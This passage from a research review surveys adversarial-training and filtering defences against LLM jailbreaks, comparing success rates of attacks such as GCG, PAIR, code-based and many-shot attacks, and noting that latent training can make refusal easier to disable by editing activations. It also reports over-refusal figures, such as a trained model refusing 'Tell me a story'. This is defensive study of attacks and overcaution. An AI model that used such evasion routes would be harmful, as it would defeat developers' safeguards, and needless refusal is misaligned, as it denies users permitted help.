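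The perturbations were essential, since the same fine-tuning without them changed GCG's success by at most one request in 40. To check for gradient masking, Xhonneux and colleagues attacked the vectors with no size limit, which defeated every model they had trained. They report a correlation of 0.99 between robustness to altered vectors and robustness to GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 is what such a correlation would have with just four models.

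*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies perturbations deeper in the network as well. The method alters activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next, at four layers spread through the model. The reasoning is that activations represent meaning more abstractly than tokens do, so a small change to them could stand in for many different prompts.

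On Llama-3-8B, the most successful attack tested worked 48.8% of the time before training. Ordinary training on refusals lowered this to 13.5%, and adding perturbations lowered it to 6.8%. For PAIR, refusal training alone raised the success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, while adding perturbations lowered it to 3.3%. Training with perturbations took nine times as many passes as refusal training alone and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%.

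Both methods need access to the model's weights, and neither is few-shot. The table compares the data they use with the data used by the filters and two later methods. The number for CAT and CAPO follows from the batch sizes and training lengths that Xhonneux and colleagues report.

| Method | Examples of attacks or harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Rapid Response | 1 observed attack per strategy, plus up to 1,000 generated variants |
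| Constitutional Classifiers | Written rules and descriptions of known techniques, with generated data |
| CAT and CAPO | About 1,200 harmful requests |
| Distributional adversarial training (2026) | 1,600 generated prompts for 100 harmful requests |
| Target-free latent training (2026) | 1,000 harmful requests |

The training sets for CAT and CAPO are small compared with those for images, but they contain a wide range of harmful requests. They include none of the attacks used in the tests. A developer who has seen one new jailbreak couldn't simply add it to these sets, since the perturbations are supposed to cover it in advance.

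### Whether the training covers new families

Models that resist an elaborate optimised attack can still fail when someone makes an ordinary change to the wording of a request. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) explains this by separating two sources of error. Adversarial training searches for the worst case close to each training prompt, but the training prompts cover only a small part of the ways people could ask for something harmful. Hu and colleagues cite Schmidt and colleagues' proof that robustness can take more data than accuracy.

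They therefore generate the missing prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text. It starts from a harmful answer and writes prompts that could have led to it. The method generates 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful requests, keeps the 16 that work best on the model being trained, then applies continuous attacks to those. By a theorem in the paper, the error on real prompts differs from the error on generated ones by at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the generator is from real language. The theorem doesn't establish how large $\varepsilon$ is. It also describes training on a fair sample from the generator, and the sample is no longer fair when only the most effective prompts are kept.

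*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods on seven kinds of attack. The table shows the average results for six of them and separate results for the seventh, which hides requests in code. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how harmful the answers were. "Refused" is the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model turned down.

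| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: six attacks | Code-based | Refused | Llama-3-8B: six attacks | Code-based | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 23.3 | 5.6% | 14.6 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| Sheshadri's latent training | 8.6 | 19.9 | 21.5% | 4.5 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| Hu's distributional training | 6.9 | 19.4 | 15.4% | 4.2 | 19.0 | 27.4% |
| Chen's method | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5% | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5% |

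On Qwen, Sheshadri's method reduced the average harm from six attacks by 72%, but the harm from the code-based attack by only 15%. Hu's generated prompts did hardly better on that attack. Robustness did carry over to attacks in other languages, which are among the six.

Chen and colleagues think that earlier methods failed here because their perturbations kept producing the same kind of harmful answer. Their method trains many perturbations at once to change the model's later activations strongly and in different directions. They measure this with the nuclear norm of a matrix whose columns are the changes. For two changes of length 1, the norm is 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. In a test on Qwen, training on the 64 most different of 512 perturbations worked as well as training on all of them, so variety apparently mattered more than number, as it did with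 generated images.

Other results suggest that a defence may need few attack examples, or none, if the model can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts a small number of a model's attention heads, the components that determine which words influence which. A model trained this way on plainly worded harmful requests alone rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding two families of jailbreaks to the training data raised that only to 96.58%. This makes it more plausible that some of the gain in Rapid Response came from covering more harmful topics.

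Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that most new jailbreaks recombine a limited set of older tricks, and that models trained on varied combinations of those tricks resist unseen attacks better. If so, a code-based attack that gets past several defences could be a combination of old tricks that those defences weren't trained on.

*DARWIN* (2026), which trains a filter against an attacker that keeps inventing strategies, reports more modest gains on attack families left out of training. As the attacker's collection grew from 50 strategies to 200, the success rate of the excluded families fell from 54% to 26%, compared with 49% for a filter trained against a fixed collection of 50. More strategies helped, but about a quarter of the unfamiliar attacks still worked, even though the filter trained on far more strategies than the six in Rapid Response.

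### Refusing harmless requests

The same method can appear to cause few or many refusals of harmless requests, depending on which requests the test uses. Sheshadri and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests after latent training. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model with that method and tested it on harmless requests that sound dangerous, it refused 38.4% of them, up from 10.0%. The two groups used different training data, but the difficulty of the requests probably explains most of the gap.

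Chen's method roughly doubled wrongful refusals on both models in the table, but the other methods increased them more. Mistral-7B refused slightly more borderline requests with Chen's method than with Hu's, 4.2% compared with 3.3%. Chen and colleagues also trained on 1,000 other requests from the benchmark that measures these refusals, so the rate could be higher for other kinds of borderline requests.

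Models can also learn to refuse requests because of how they are phrased. The harmful requests in common training sets are mostly commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained with R2D2 refused even "Tell me a story". It answered only 42.5% of simple harmless requests phrased as commands. The problem didn't show up on standard benchmarks because they present questions without chat formatting. When that formatting was added, the same model refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions.

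For a widely used service, even a small increase in the refusal rate affects many people. Sharma's later filter raised the rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals per million requests. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, that is 38 extra refusals for every attack, and most of them would be mistakes.

### Attackers who adapt

Tests with fixed attacks can't show what happens once attackers know about a defence. Peng and colleagues built their method around this problem. They note that attackers publicly broke some strong defences within hours of release, including one that retrained a model's internal representations. They propose expecting new jailbreaks, detecting them and quickly retraining a filter. They also warn that attackers who know how the filter learns might be able to design attacks that evade it, which their benchmark doesn't test.

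When attacker and filter improve in turn, the filter's advantage can be short-lived. In *DARWIN*, an attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against a filter from the 50-strategy stage. Later filters resisted earlier attackers better, so training against new strategies didn't erase their resistance to old ones. These results support retraining the filter regularly rather than training it once.

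Adversarial training inside the model has held up in some tests and failed in others. Xhonneux and colleagues ran a published attack that adapts its prompts to the target model. It succeeded every time against the original Phi-3-Mini and never against the CAT and CAPO versions. However, they used the attack's standard commands and did not redesign it to defeat their training. Sheshadri and colleagues found their latent-trained Llama-3 hard to jailbreak by hand, but they still succeeded. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that latent training concentrated refusal in fewer internal directions. This matters for models with public weights, because it gave attackers who can edit the activations a more effective way to disable refusal.

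There is little evidence on newer and larger models. The largest model in the studies by Xhonneux, Sheshadri, Hu and Chen has 14 billion parameters. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) tests a few-shot defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable model. The defence adds example refusals to the prompt and requires no training. It lowered the success rates of two multi-turn attacks only from 88.9% to 86.5% and from 95.7% to 94.0%. The paper proposes a different version that places one fixed safety demonstration at the end of the input.

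Rapid response also comes too late to protect the victims of the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues expect it to work best when misuse takes many interactions, because the developer can then notice and block the strategy before much harm is done. If a single answer could cause great damage, they consider rapid response alone inadequate. The method also assumes that someone can recognise a harmful answer after the model has given it. In their experiments, they used another language model to do this.
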